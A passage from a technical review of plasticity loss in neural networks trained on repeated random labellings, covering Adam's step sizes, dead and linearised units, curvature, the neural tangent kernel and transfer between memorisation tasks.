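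In the same study, ResNet-18 kept nearly perfect training accuracy on both image sets when the experimenters added a penalty on large weights. This design could therefore fit the labels in the time allowed, even on tasks this large, so the network without the penalty probably failed because of the state its earlier training had left it in.

### Are the later tasks harder?

Every random labelling comes from the same distribution, so a falling score is unlikely to be caused by later labellings being harder to memorise. If fresh networks average 98% on the first labelling, they should also average 98% on the fortieth. A single labelling may be slightly easier or harder by luck, but each of the ten runs by Kumar and colleagues drew its own images and labels, so the harder labellings would have to fall late in most of the runs to produce a steady decline in the average.

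The later labellings do not seem to be harder than the earlier ones, since a network that kept its plasticity learned them just as well. *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* subtracted averages and restrained the biases in the CIFAR-10 MLP, which then averaged 98.5% accuracy over tasks 31 to 50 and 99.0% over tasks 181 to 200.

The first task is the only one where the network has no earlier labels to unlearn. This could cause a drop between the first task and the second, but it cannot explain a decline that continues from the fifth to the fiftieth, because every switch replaces about 90% of the labels. If anything, familiarity with the images should make the later tasks easier.

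Kastner and colleagues found a related sign that the problem is in the network, since its weights changed between tasks but the tasks all came from one distribution. In each of ten runs, they trained a network on 35 random labellings of MNIST images. Average accuracy tended to be lower on tasks that the network started with more uneven weight matrices, which stretch their inputs much more in some directions than in others.

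### Does a larger network lose less?

The studies appear to disagree about whether a network's size prevents the decline. In the 2022 experiments, wider and deeper networks declined less, and those with about a million parameters improved instead. ResNet-18 has eleven times as many parameters but still declined. The results disagree less when compared by the number of parameters per image to memorise.

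| Study and network | Parameters | Images | Parameters per image | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyle and colleagues (2022), largest MLPs | About 1 million | 1,000 | About 1,000 | Improved |
| *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations*, ReLU MLP with centred inputs | 318,410 | 1,200 | 265 | Fell from 98.1% to 11.3% |
| Liu and Mou, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | About 11 million | 50,000 | 220 | Declined |
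| Liu and Mou, ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet | About 11 million | 100,000 | 110 | Declined |
| Kumar and colleagues, MLP on MNIST | 89,610 | 1,200 | 75 | Declined or performed poorly |
| Liu and Mou, MLP on MNIST | 340,000 to 400,000 | 5,120 | 66 to 79 | Fell from 100% to chance |

The only networks that improved had several times as many parameters per image as any of the others. This fits the suggestion by Lyle and colleagues (2022) that a large network would also decline if the task were hard enough. But the ratio cannot be the whole explanation, because the second network in the table stayed accurate for 50 tasks once the experimenters centred its hidden layers as well as its inputs, without changing its size. The networks that improved also fitted numerical targets with a squared error, whereas the others learned labels with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as a network becomes more confident,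 even after it has every label right.

Kumar and colleagues found less benefit from size. They made every hidden layer four times as wide and reran some of their task sequences. The wider networks evidently still lost plasticity, because the remedy the team proposed reduced the loss. Adding two hidden layers also changed the performance of the untreated network little. These were modest increases in size, so much larger networks might still improve.

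### Optimiser, learning rate and task length

All the collapses to chance described above happened with Adam. Kumar and colleagues found less plasticity loss when they repeated their experiments with plain SGD. They tuned the learning rate separately for each optimiser, so the comparison does not isolate what Adam does differently. The initial weights also mattered. Over the first five random labellings of CIFAR-10 images, their untreated network did worse with the default initial weights in PyTorch, a common software library, than with four other standard schemes. Early scores, and those of any freshly initialised baseline network, therefore depend partly on how the experimenter draws the initial weights.

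A lower learning rate can prevent the decline, but other remedies can give higher accuracy. The clearest comparison, in *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations*, uses real labels. A convolutional network learned 500 tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two ImageNet classes apart. At a learning rate of 0.001, it ended 28.2 points behind a fresh network. At 0.0001, it did not fall behind, but its accuracy averaged only 75.0% over the run, compared with about 90% for networks that used a successful remedy at the higher rate.

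The evidence on task length also comes from real labels, because the random-label experiments kept task length fixed. The same study lengthened tasks built from five CIFAR-100 classes from 780 updates to as many as 7,800 and measured accuracy over the first 780 updates of later tasks. With ReLU, this early accuracy was 13.1 points lower for 2,340-update tasks than for 780-update tasks, and 29.5 points lower for 7,800-update tasks. With ELU, the longest tasks lowered early accuracy by only 1.2 points, and with an activation function designed to resist plasticity loss, they raised it by 4.6 points. Longer training on each task can therefore make a network slower to learn the next one, but the effect depends heavily on the activation function.

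## What changes inside a network that can no longer memorise?

As a network loses its ability to memorise, some of its units stop responding, its weights grow, and correcting its answer for one image increasingly disturbs its answers for others. Researchers have proposed each of these changes as the cause of plasticity loss. Some of the damage starts within a few updates of a task switch, so this section begins with what happens to the gradient at that moment.

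### Oversized steps after the labels change

Suppose a network has memorised a random label for each image and gives that label a probability of 0.999. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient at each output is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The gradient at the memorised label's output is therefore 0.999 − 1 = −0.001. If an image then gets a different label, the target at that output falls to 0 and the gradient becomes 0.999, about a thousand times as large. If the network splits the remaining probability evenly among the other nine labels, the loss on that image rises to about 9.1, compared with 2.3 for guessing uniformly.

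Adam handles such a jump badly. With its usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, it updates a weight as follows:

m_t = 0.9 m_{t−1} + 0.1 g_t

v_t = 0.999 v_{t−1} + 0.001 g_t²

change in weight = −α m_t / √v_t

Here g_t is the gradient at update t, α is the learning rate, and m and v are the running averages of the gradient and its square. The full version also adds a small constant, ε, to the denominator and corrects for both averages starting at zero. This correction is negligible by a late task switch, so the example below leaves it out.

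Take a weight whose gradient has long been 0.001 and then jumps to a steady 1.

| Updates since the jump | m | √v | Size of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.0 α |
| 1 | 0.101 | 0.032 | 3.2 α |
| 12 | 0.718 | 0.109 | 6.6 α |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.309 | 3.2 α |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.795 | 1.3 α |

The steps stay too long until v adjusts to the new gradient, which takes thousands of updates. On the same steady gradient, a fresh network would take steps of exactly α, because Adam corrects for averages that start at zero. Over 100 updates, the weight in the older network would move about 466 α instead of 100 α. With a learning rate α of 0.001, that is 0.47, which is large for a first-layer weight in an MNIST network, since PyTorch by default initialises these weights between −0.036 and 0.036.

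Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, derived the general formula while studying reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards and its targets also change abruptly. If the gradient grows by a factor k, the step n updates later is

α × [β₁ⁿ + k(1 − β₁ⁿ)] / √[β₂ⁿ + k²(1 − β₂ⁿ)],

where β₁ and β₂ are the two decay rates. The result depends surprisingly little on k once k is large. A tenfold jump still gives a peak of about 5.2 α.

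Lyle and colleagues (2023) trained an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to memorise random labels for 5,000 MNIST images, then drew new labels and continued training. With Adam's default settings, training quickly became unstable, and most of the ReLU units stopped responding. They fixed this by lowering β₂ from 0.999 to 0.9 and adding 0.001 to Adam's running average of squared gradients before taking the square root.

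Each change would shorten some of the steps in the example. With equal decay rates, m² can never exceed v, because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so no step can be longer than α. The added constant mainly affects the period before the switch, when a gradient of 0.001 would produce a step of only 0.03 α, so the weights barely change once the network has finished memorising. Lyle and colleagues made the two changes together, so their experiment does not show how much each contributed. *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026) reviews related work in reinforcement learning and concludes that bringing the decay rates closer together can reduce some of these failures, though equal rates are not always best.

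Oversized steps are only part of the explanation, since the ELU network on MNIST collapsed even after Adam's averages were reset. Something about the direction of the updates must also do harm.

### Erasing the old labels

In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a small MLP until it had memorised one set of random MNIST labels, then reshuffled the labels and continued training from the same weights and optimiser state. Training after the reshuffle had two phases. In the first, which they call erasing, the network's confidence in the old labels fell quickly and its predictions became more evenly spread. In the second, disentanglement, the network learned the new labels and its predictions became confident again.

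The network erases the old labels first because that is the quickest way to lower the loss. A confident wrong answer has a loss of 9.1 and an even guess only 2.3, so the network can lower its loss a lot just by becoming less confident. The same kind of change works for every relabelled image, whereas learning the new labels requires different changes for different images.

The number of dead units rose sharply during erasing. Lyle and colleagues (2024) traced the process in an MLP with one hidden layer:

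1. Over roughly the first hundred updates, the network's outputs shrank towards zero, which made its predictions less confident.
2. The network could have shrunk its outputs by reducing the weights of the output layer, but it mostly reduced the activity of the hidden units.
3. A ReLU unit's activity falls when its preactivation falls, and for many units the gradient pushed the preactivation down for every image at once.
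4. Adam's oversized steps carried some units so far that their preactivations became negative for all images within a handful of updates.

When the team reset Adam's state before the new labels arrived, about half as many units died. The oversized steps therefore caused about half the deaths in this network, and the downward push was enough to cause the rest.

Some dead units recovered during disentanglement, when the gradients for different images began to point in different directions. A dead unit's own weights get no gradient, so gradient updates can revive it only by changing the layers below it. The first layer has no layers below it, so a unit there that is dead for every image in a fixed set stays dead unless something other than the gradient, such as weight decay or leftover momentum, moves its weights.

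### Units that become linear

Leaky ReLU always passes some gradient, so its units cannot die, but they can fail through what Lyle and colleagues (2024) call linearisation. If a unit's preactivations are all positive, or all negative, leaky ReLU only multiplies them by a constant. The unit still learns, but it contributes only what a linear function could. An ordinary ReLU unit becomes linear when its preactivations are all positive, and a smooth activation function is nearly linear when they vary little. For several activation functions, the number of linearised units in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 spiked right after a task switch.

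The evidence was clearest in ResNet-18. Within a run, the loss tended to rise and fall with the number of linearised units. This also happened with leaky ReLU and the absolute-value function, where counting dead units would have revealed nothing. Some networks with many linearised units never did better than guessing.

Whether linearisation itself prevents memorisation is less clear. Lyle and colleagues (2024) made every weight in a freshly initialised MLP positive, so that all the units in its second layer were linear. The network failed to learn a correctly labelled subset of MNIST in 2,000 updates. But positive weights also make the units respond very similarly to one another, which could be the real reason the network failed.

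A network can be completely linear and still memorise random labels if the task is small enough. In *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) trained a linear network on a sequence of random labellings of 1,280 MNIST images. Its error stayed low throughout, while ReLU and leaky ReLU networks got worse and eventually had higher error than the linear one. A linear map from 784 pixels to ten outputs has 7,840 weights, which is enough to memorise labels for 1,280 images. Linearisation should do more harm on larger image sets, where a linear map would no longer be enough.

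### Growing weights

Weights also tend to grow as a network memorises one labelling after another. Lyle and colleagues (2024) trained several architectures on repeatedly re-randomised CIFAR-10 labels for 15 million updates, ten times as many as in Kumar and colleagues' 50-task format. The weights grew in every architecture that lost plasticity, but the pattern depended on whether the network had normalisation layers.

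In networks with normalisation, performance on new tasks declined smoothly as the weights grew. Kastner and colleagues describe why this can happen. A normalisation layer rescales its input, so doubling all the weights before it leaves the output unchanged, and only the direction of the weights matters. An update of a given size changes that direction less when the weights are larger. If the weights double in size, the same update changes the network's behaviour about half as much, which effectively lowers the learning rate even though its setting is the same.

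In networks without normalisation, the weights grew rapidly at first and then levelled off because many units had saturated. A dead ReLU unit passes back no gradient, so the weights that feed it stop growing. Growing weights can cause plasticity loss, but weight size is not a reliable measure of it, because a network whose units died early may have smaller weights and far worse plasticity than one that is still learning.

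Large weights can also make training unstable, because they amplify small changes in the layer before them. Weights often grow unevenly across layers too. In a small MLP trained on slowly changing numerical targets, Lyle and colleagues (2024) found that the weights of the input, hidden and output layers grew at markedly different rates. Updates of the same size then have very different effects depending on the layer, so no single learning rate suits them all.

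### Steep and flat directions

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's weights, and it describes how the loss curves around their current values. Its eigenvalues measure this curvature in a set of perpendicular directions. A large eigenvalue means that the slope of the loss changes quickly as the weights move in that direction, and one near zero means that the slope hardly changes.

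Both extremes can slow learning. For a simple bowl-shaped loss, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error in a direction with eigenvalue λ by (1 − αλ). If αλ is above 2, the error grows with every step, so the steepest direction limits the learning rate. If αλ is tiny, the error barely shrinks. Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, turn this into a threshold. To remove all but a fraction γ of the error within K steps, a direction needs an eigenvalue of at least about

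−ln(γ) / (αK).

Over a task of 30,000 updates with a learning rate of 0.001, the error falls by 99.9% along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.23, but by only 7% along one with an eigenvalue a hundred times smaller. The formula applies to plain gradient descent on a simplified network, so the exact numbers would differ with Adam. It still explains why a network can learn slowly without being stuck, as Lyle and colleagues (2023) found in their probes.

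Lyle and colleagues (2023) tested whether training itself increases the curvature of the loss landscape, or whether any movement away from the initial weights does. They trained one network by reinforcement learning to choose the action that matched an MNIST digit, and moved the weights of a second copy in random steps of the same lengths. The maximum curvature increased in both, but much faster in the trained network. The trained network's gradients for different images also began to conflict, so that lowering the loss on some images raised it on others. This did not happen in the copy. Gradient descent had evidently left the network harder to train than random steps of the same size did.

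Lewandowski and colleagues looked at flat directions instead. At the start of each task they estimated the effective rank of the Hessian, the number of directions needed to account for 99% of its total curvature. The effective rank tended to fall as networks with nonlinear units lost plasticity on random labels for MNIST and CIFAR-10. It also fell on Permuted MNIST and on pairs of ImageNet classes. The Hessian was too large to compute in full, so they estimated its rank from the gradients of individual images. When they checked the estimate against an exact calculation in a small network, it was accurate over the first few tasks and followed the overall trend after that.

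Prakash and colleagues call this loss of curved directions spectral collapse. In a convolutional network learning one pair of ImageNet classes after another, many eigenvalues were clearly positive at the start of task 50, but nearly all had fallen towards zero by task 300. Networks that started a task with more curved directions tended to finish it with higher accuracy. Prakash and colleagues did not test random labels.

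The two findings are compatible, because the loss can curve more sharply in a few directions and become flatter in most others. Some of the flatness may come from the network's overconfidence. With cross-entropy loss, the curvature at an output with probability p is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for an even guess among ten labels but only 0.001 at p = 0.999. This effect would disappear once the network had unlearned its old answers, so a low count at the start of a task does not necessarily mean lasting damage.

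### When correcting one image changes the others

The neural tangent kernel describes the same problem in terms of the network's answers. For a network with one output, it is a table with a row and a column for every image. Each entry is the product of two gradients,

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where ∇f(x) lists how the output for image x would change with each weight. If a gradient step raises the output for x, K(x, x′) shows how much it also raises the output for x′. Researchers call the table "empirical" when they compute it from an actual network, since the original theory concerned infinitely wide ones.

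Suppose the table covers two images, with 1 in each diagonal entry and 0.9 in the entry linking them. Its eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, so training can raise both outputs together 19 times as fast as it can raise one and lower the other. If the linking entry is 0.99, the ratio is 199. Random labels often require different answers for similar images, so learning them depends heavily on the slower of these two changes.

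*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* argues that this imbalance between eigenvalues is common to the various failures. The learning rate has to be low enough for the fastest direction, so the network barely learns along the slowest ones. Raising all the eigenvalues together would not help, because the learning rate would have to fall in proportion. A network that may face any task next should therefore have eigenvalues of similar size, although they normally become uneven while it learns a particular task.

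Lyle and colleagues (2024) computed the kernel for samples of 64 images. In a ReLU network that had memorised a series of random labellings and accumulated dead units, the images fell into blocks whose outputs tended to move together. A leaky ReLU network showed a similar but weaker pattern. A network trained on numerical targets with a large average did too, although it had trained for only a few hundred updates and the causes were quite different.

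Prakash and colleagues show that the kernel has the same nonzero eigenvalues as a standard approximation to the Hessian, once each output is weighted by the curvature of the loss at that output. An uneven kernel and a shortage of curved directions are therefore largely two descriptions of the same condition. They describe why learning is slow, but not how the network got into that state.

Kastner and colleagues trace the unevenness to individual layers. A weight matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches its input in different directions, and its condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. In a convolutional network learning random labels for CIFAR-10, the condition number grew roughly exponentially in every layer except the last. The gradient passes back through the same matrices, so any component along a direction with a singular value of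 0.01 reaches the layer below at 1% of its size.

They also tested this by changing the matrices directly. They initialised networks with some singular values set to 1 and the rest at a scale of 0.00001, keeping the overall size of each matrix fixed. The fewer large singular values a network had, the longer it took to fit a subset of MNIST perfectly. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but 0.00001 is extreme. In their theoretical analysis of a two-layer linear network, the minimum learning time grows only with the logarithm of the condition number, so moderately uneven singular values may slow learning only a little.

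### Why preactivations keep sinking

*Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations*, by Nakatsuka and Kubo, gives the most detailed account of how the damage builds up. They start from the downward push during erasing and ask why it returns at every switch.

As a network learns a labelling, its output weights line up with the labels. A hidden unit that is active for an image comes to support that image's label. When the label changes, the support becomes an error, and reducing the unit's activity lowers the loss. In a simplified model with ten labels and fixed features, the average push on the unit's preactivation is

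downward push = 0.9 κ Σ c_n φ(z_n) φ′(z_n),

where the sum runs over the images. z_n is the unit's preactivation for image n, φ is the activation function and φ′ its slope. κ measures how closely the output weights match the old labels. It is positive whenever the network has done better than chance, assuming each label is equally common. c_n depends on the inputs, and is positive if none of them is negative.

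The product φφ′ explains why the activation function matters so much:

- For ReLU, the product is positive when the unit is active and zero when it is not. The unit is pushed down as long as it responds to anything, and nothing pushes it back up.
- For leaky ReLU, negative preactivations give a negative product, which pushes the unit up. With a slope of 0.1, the two forces balance when the average preactivation is 1.72 standard deviations below zero. The unit's preactivation is then positive for only about 4% of images.
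- ELU also has a balance point, but the point gets deeper as the preactivations spread out. Since ELU flattens for very negative values, the slope there is close to zero and little gradient gets through.

For a function symmetric about zero, such as tanh or a straight line, the two forces balance at an average of zero. This fits the experiment by Lewandowski and colleagues, in which tanh and linear networks kept their plasticity on 1,280 images. But the tanh network did lose plasticity when they used all of MNIST, so symmetry is not enough on harder tasks.

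Nakatsuka and Kubo checked the first step in MNIST networks with one hidden layer, each using one of five activation functions. Between 82% and 100% of the live units shifted downwards in the first 200 updates after a switch. The formula predicted the direction of the push for at least 90% of units, except with leaky ReLU, where it was right only about half the time in later tasks. It accounted for only 13% to 60% of the size of the push.

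They tested the later steps by intervening. The push reaches a unit's average preactivation through the average of its inputs and through its bias. Subtracting the average from the inputs of only one hidden layer protected that layer, but the other was still lost. When they did this for both layers, the biases slowly drifted downwards instead, which explains that network's late decline and why restraining the biases prevented it.

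Next they stopped the preactivations from spreading out by capping the size of each unit's weights after the first task. An ELU network on CIFAR-10 averaged 86.0% accuracy over tasks 31 to 50 with the cap and 10.1% without it. The cap made no difference to a ReLU network, as the theory predicts, because ReLU has no balance point to deepen. But on a sequence of tasks with real labels, the cap made the ELU network slightly worse, contrary to a related prediction.

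The last test isolates the loss of slope. At a task switch, it replaces the slopes used to pass the gradient back through a network's second hidden layer with slopes from another point in training, leaving the weights, outputs and loss unchanged. Giving a degraded network its earlier slopes raised its accuracy on the next task by 21 to 76 points, depending on the setting. Giving a healthy network the degraded slopes lowered its accuracy by 6 to 68 points. The direction was the same in all ten runs of every comparison, and changing the learning rate alone did not reproduce the benefit. Loss of slope can therefore cause plasticity loss by itself, at least in these small networks.

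The main experiments behind this account used Adam and small networks without normalisation layers, and the mechanism did not explain why networks with batch normalisation declined. In an image transformer, four of eight predictions made in advance were wrong. On Permuted MNIST, degraded slopes slowed learning as expected, but restoring the early slopes did not help. Restraining the biases of a convolutional network that had already declined restored some of its slopes but did not reliably improve its accuracy, so preventing the damage is easier than repairing it.

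### Which changes are causes?

Many of these changes happen together, so a correlation between one of them and plasticity loss is weak evidence that it is the cause. Lyle and colleagues (2023) proposed a stricter test, reasoning that if a quantity causes plasticity loss, its relationship with plasticity should have the same sign in different settings.

In one study, researchers trained 128 networks by reinforcement learning on image-classification problems turned into simple games, varying the images, rewards, optimisers and random seeds. One version of the game used random labels. They measured plasticity with probes and compared it with four quantities: the size of the weights, the rank of the weight matrices, the rank of the features (roughly, how many independent patterns the last hidden layer produces) and the share of inactive units. None of the four was consistently related to plasticity,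 as each rose with plasticity in one problem and fell as plasticity rose in another. For example, larger weights went with more plasticity loss on CIFAR-10 images but with slightly less on MNIST.

Lewandowski and colleagues found similar exceptions on random labels when they changed only the activation function. The leaky ReLU network lost plasticity even though its updates were getting larger, so the cause was not that its weights had stopped moving. In the tanh network, the rank of the features fell without any loss of plasticity. They then added a penalty that kept the feature rank high in a leaky ReLU network, but it still lost plasticity. Between tasks 5 and 10, both its feature rank and its error rose.

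The number of dead units is an equally unreliable sign of whether a network can still learn. In Nakatsuka and Kubo's experiments with pairs of ImageNet classes, 48.6% of the units in the last hidden layer were dead in the network that kept its plasticity at a low learning rate. The remaining units were evidently enough for a task with two classes.

These results show that none of these quantities causes every case, but each may still cause some. For example, a network with no live units cannot learn. The sign test is also reliable only when the relationship is steady, and for weight size it is not, because weights stop growing when units die. Lewandowski and colleagues found no such exceptions for the number of curved directions, but their evidence is also a correlation, and they say it is unclear why networks lose curvature.

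Lyle and colleagues (2024) conclude that several mechanisms can each cause plasticity loss. They call two mechanisms independent if, on some task, completely preventing one still leaves a loss caused by the other. Shifting preactivations and growing weights are independent in this sense. In long runs, a convolutional network with layer normalisation, which stabilises the preactivations, still lost plasticity until they also penalised large weights. On a sequence of wildlife photographs from different locations, a network with the weight penalty lost plasticity until they added layer normalisation.

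## Can learning one random labelling help with the next?

A network that has memorised one random labelling of a set of images often memorises the next faster than a fresh network would. The old labels carry no information about the new ones, but both tasks use the same images. To give two similar photographs different labels, a network needs features that respond differently to them, and a fresh network responds to both in much the same way. Features that distinguish individual images remain useful under a new labelling because, with ten labels, any two images have a nine in ten chance of getting different ones.

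### How much time an earlier labelling saves

Yu and Guth (2026), in *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, measured how much training on one random labelling speeds up learning another, using all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They trained a convolutional network with normalisation layers on one random labelling, copied it at many points during training, and trained each copy on a second random labelling of the same images. Accuracy on a random labelling rises along an S-shaped curve, so they summarised each run by the epoch at which the curve was steepest. After a warm-up of about five epochs, each further epoch on the first labelling made this point come about one epoch earlier on the second. This suggests that much of memorising is preparation that any labelling would need.

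They then varied the first task:

- With random labels on one half of the images, followed by random labels on the other half, the saving was slightly more than one epoch per epoch. The network did not need to have seen the same images before, only images of the same kind.
- With images made of random pixels, the saving grew very quickly for a few epochs and then levelled off. For a while, training on random pixels was more efficient than training on the second task itself.
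- With new random labels for the same photographs after every epoch, there was no saving, and the network was slower on the second task than a fresh one.

The last variant is in effect a chain of random-label tasks, each lasting about 390 updates, and the network loses plasticity by the usual definition. Whether an earlier labelling helps or hurts can therefore depend on how long the network trains on it.

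Some of the saving comes from the growth of the last layer's weights, which reached 23.7 times their original size over 45 epochs. Larger output weights pass larger gradients back to the layers below, which then learn faster at the same learning rate. (Growing weights have the opposite effect when a normalisation layer follows them.) When Yu and Guth kept the last layer and reset the rest of the network, much of the saving remained. When they also scaled that layer back to its original size, the saving disappeared. The convolutional weights had grown by only 14%, and scaling them back made almost no difference, so their benefit came from what the network had learned.

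### What the early layers learn from noise

In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) give the fullest account of what the early layers learn. They trained networks on randomly labelled images and then on a separate set of images with either random or real labels. Before the second task, they gave each network a new output layer. Except in ResNet-18, they also scaled each layer's weights back to their original size, so that weight growth could not explain a speed-up. In one experiment, a deep convolutional network called VGG16 first memorised 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, each randomly assigned one of five labels. It then learned 25,000 other images faster than a fresh network did, whether the labels were random or real, though its final test accuracy on the real labels was lower.

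Their explanation starts from the way images vary. A first-layer filter sees a small patch of an image, and patches vary much more in some directions than in others. In CIFAR-10 patches of five by five pixels, the variance along the first principal direction is 12.3 and along the second only 1.45. Maennel and colleagues proved that training on random labels ties the first-layer weights to these directions. The theorem assumes that the inputs follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centred on zero and that the initial weights favour no direction. When all the variances differ, the proof comes down to a symmetry argument:

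1. Reverse one principal direction in all the inputs and all the first-layer weights. The first layer uses only products of inputs and weights, which stay the same, so training proceeds exactly as before, in mirror image.
2. The reversed inputs and initial weights are just as likely as the original ones. The labels are random, so they don't favour either version.
3. The trained weights must therefore be as likely as their mirror images. If the weights along this direction were correlated with those along another, the reversal would flip the sign of the correlation, so the correlation has to be zero.

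The trained weights thus vary independently along the principal directions of the data. This is also true of an untrained network, simply because its weights vary equally in every direction. Training makes the variation unequal. In experiments, the weights varied most along directions in which the data had fairly high variance, and less along those in which it had the highest. Maennel and colleagues have no formal explanation for this pattern, but they found it with real labels as well. The filters of networks trained on CIFAR-10 also stayed closely aligned with the data, even though photographs are not Gaussian.

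To test whether alignment causes the speed-up, they replaced the trained filters of a small network with random ones that had the same covariance, meaning the same amount of variation along each direction. This recovered almost the whole benefit. They also built filters without any training on random labels, by setting them to the 16 leading principal directions of each layer's input. For a network with three convolutional layers, the table compares training accuracy on real labels using these filters and using filters from a network that had memorised random labels.

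| Layers initialised this way | Built from the images, 100 updates | Random-label training, 100 updates | Built from the images, 1,000 updates | Random-label training, 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 31% | 58% | 58% |
| First | 34% | 37% | 61% | 70% |
| First two | 38% | 39% | 67% | 75% |
| All three | 41% | 41% | 68% | 78% |

The choice of directions mattered a great deal. With the 16 directions of lowest variance in the first layer, accuracy after 100 updates was 15%, half that of an ordinary fresh network. But the table also shows that alignment does not explain the whole benefit, since after 1,000 updates the filters trained on random labels were ten points ahead in accuracy.

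Yu and Guth reached a similar conclusion. When they removed the learned covariance from the convolutional weights, the benefit disappeared. When they kept only the covariance, the benefit levelled off after about ten epochs, whereas with the complete weights it kept growing. Their random-pixel result is even harder to explain by alignment, because independent pixels have almost no principal directions for the weights to match.

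Features that distinguish individual images may not help a network recognise what the images show. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) tested features learned from random labels by classifying each image according to its nearest neighbours in feature space. Without data augmentation (training on altered copies of each image), the classifications were no better than guessing. With augmentation, the features were useful even on other datasets, presumably because altered copies of an image share its label, giving the network a small pattern to learn. Maennel and colleagues left out augmentation to avoid this pattern. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) found that features learned from random labels were less informative than random features. This suggests that memorisation does not always produce useful features, but the study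 compared finished representations and did not measure how quickly a network could learn from them.

### When the later layers cancel the benefit

The same VGG16 design learned the second task more slowly than a fresh network when Maennel and colleagues used 50 random labels in the first task instead of five, with a slightly larger initial scale and fewer epochs. During the first task, units in the later layers responded to fewer and fewer images. In smaller networks, they tracked activity through the switch between tasks and found that it dropped abruptly in the upper layers when the new task began and did not recover. This resembles the deaths of units during erasing, but the optimiser here was SGD with momentum, so Adam's oversized steps were not the cause.

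Extra width reduced the harm. In a small convolutional network with 64, 128 or 1,024 units in the layer before the output, the version with 1,024 still had enough active units for the next task.

Maennel and colleagues trained 3,120 networks in four broader sets of experiments and concluded that random labels very often speed up later training and rarely slow it down. The CIFAR-10 results support this better than the ImageNet results. In one of the two ImageNet sets, only ResNet-18 benefited, and it was the architecture whose weights they had not scaled back. VGG16 trained faster in some ImageNet experiments and slower in others.

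### Could a network keep its features and change only the last layer?

Permuting the last layer, as Kastner and colleagues suggest, is enough only when whole classes swap labels. The network could instead relearn all its output weights while its features stay fixed, but this works only if those features can separate the images into whatever groups the new labels define.

A classical theorem gives a sense of how much this asks. Suppose there are only two labels. Each image is a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and the output layer divides the space with a flat boundary. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives the number of ways such a boundary can label p points:

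C(p, N) = 2 × [ (p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1) ],

where N is the number of adjustable weights, here the number of features plus one for the bias. For four points in a plane, N is 3 and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two missing ones give opposite corners the same label.

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) proves the formula by adding one point at a time. Every labelling that was possible before is still possible with at least one label for the new point. Both labels are possible if the boundary can pass through the new point, since a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a point leaves one fewer adjustable weight, so C(p, N−1) of the old labellings allow this. Hence C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1), and applying this repeatedly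 gives the sum.

Dividing by the 2^p possible labellings gives the share of them that a flat boundary can produce. This share equals the chance of getting fewer than N heads in p − 1 tosses of a fair coin, which is exactly one half when p = 2N. For example, N is 257 for a network with 256 features.

| Images | Share of two-way labellings that fixed features can separate |
|---|---|
| 257 or fewer | 100% |
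| 450 | 99.9% |
| 514 | 50% |
| 600 | 0.02% |
| 1,200 | Less than 1 in 10^90 |

With 1,200 images, then, the features would have to change for the network to memorise a new labelling perfectly. The calculation assumes that the features do not depend on the new labels and that the points are in general position, meaning that no N of them are linearly dependent once the constant input for the bias is included. Dead units break the second assumption. If half of the 256 units were dead, the halfway point would fall from 514 images to 258. The theorem also shows only that suitable output weights exist. Separating two nearly identical images might require very large weights, which training might not find in time.

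Most of the experiments use ten labels, which gives the last layer more weights, but to get every label right it must still separate the images of any two labels with a flat boundary. The networks of Kumar and colleagues have 100 features before the output, and any two labels cover about 240 of their 1,200 images. By Cover's formula, fixed features could separate only about 0.7% of the possible labellings of those 240 images. The ten labels form five pairs with no label in common, and the chance that fixed features could separate all five is less than one in a billion. Perfect memorisation in this standard format therefore almost always requires new features.

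The same argument is inconclusive for Kastner and colleagues' MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. These have 256 features and are trained on 2,048 images, so two labels cover about 410 images, which is below 514. Relearning the whole last layer might therefore be enough, although permuting it would not.

A network with more features than images could, in principle, keep the same features for every labelling. This may be one reason the largest MNIST networks improved from task to task while the smallest got worse. The linear network that kept its error low over many labellings of 1,280 images is an extreme case, since its features are effectively the pixels, which never change.

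### Reuse and damage in one score

A network's score on the repeated test combines the gains from reusing old features with the losses from accumulated damage. Suppose a fresh network averages 80% on a labelling. On its tenth labelling, an older network might gain 12 points from features that already separate the images and lose 12 because some of its units have died, which would also leave it at 80%. Its curve would be flat and there would be no gap between it and a fresh network, so neither way of scoring the test would show the damage. The damage could still matter on a later task where the old features don't help.

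Over a long run, the damage may also come to outweigh the benefit of reuse, because reuse can save at most the time a fresh network would need, while damage can continue until the network does no better than guessing. This may be why networks often benefit from a single switch but often collapse after dozens, though the long runs also used Adam and smaller networks. Where training limits the damage, the benefit can outweigh it, which could help explain why some networks with normalisation and weight decay improve over a chain of tasks and some transformers get faster at memorising.

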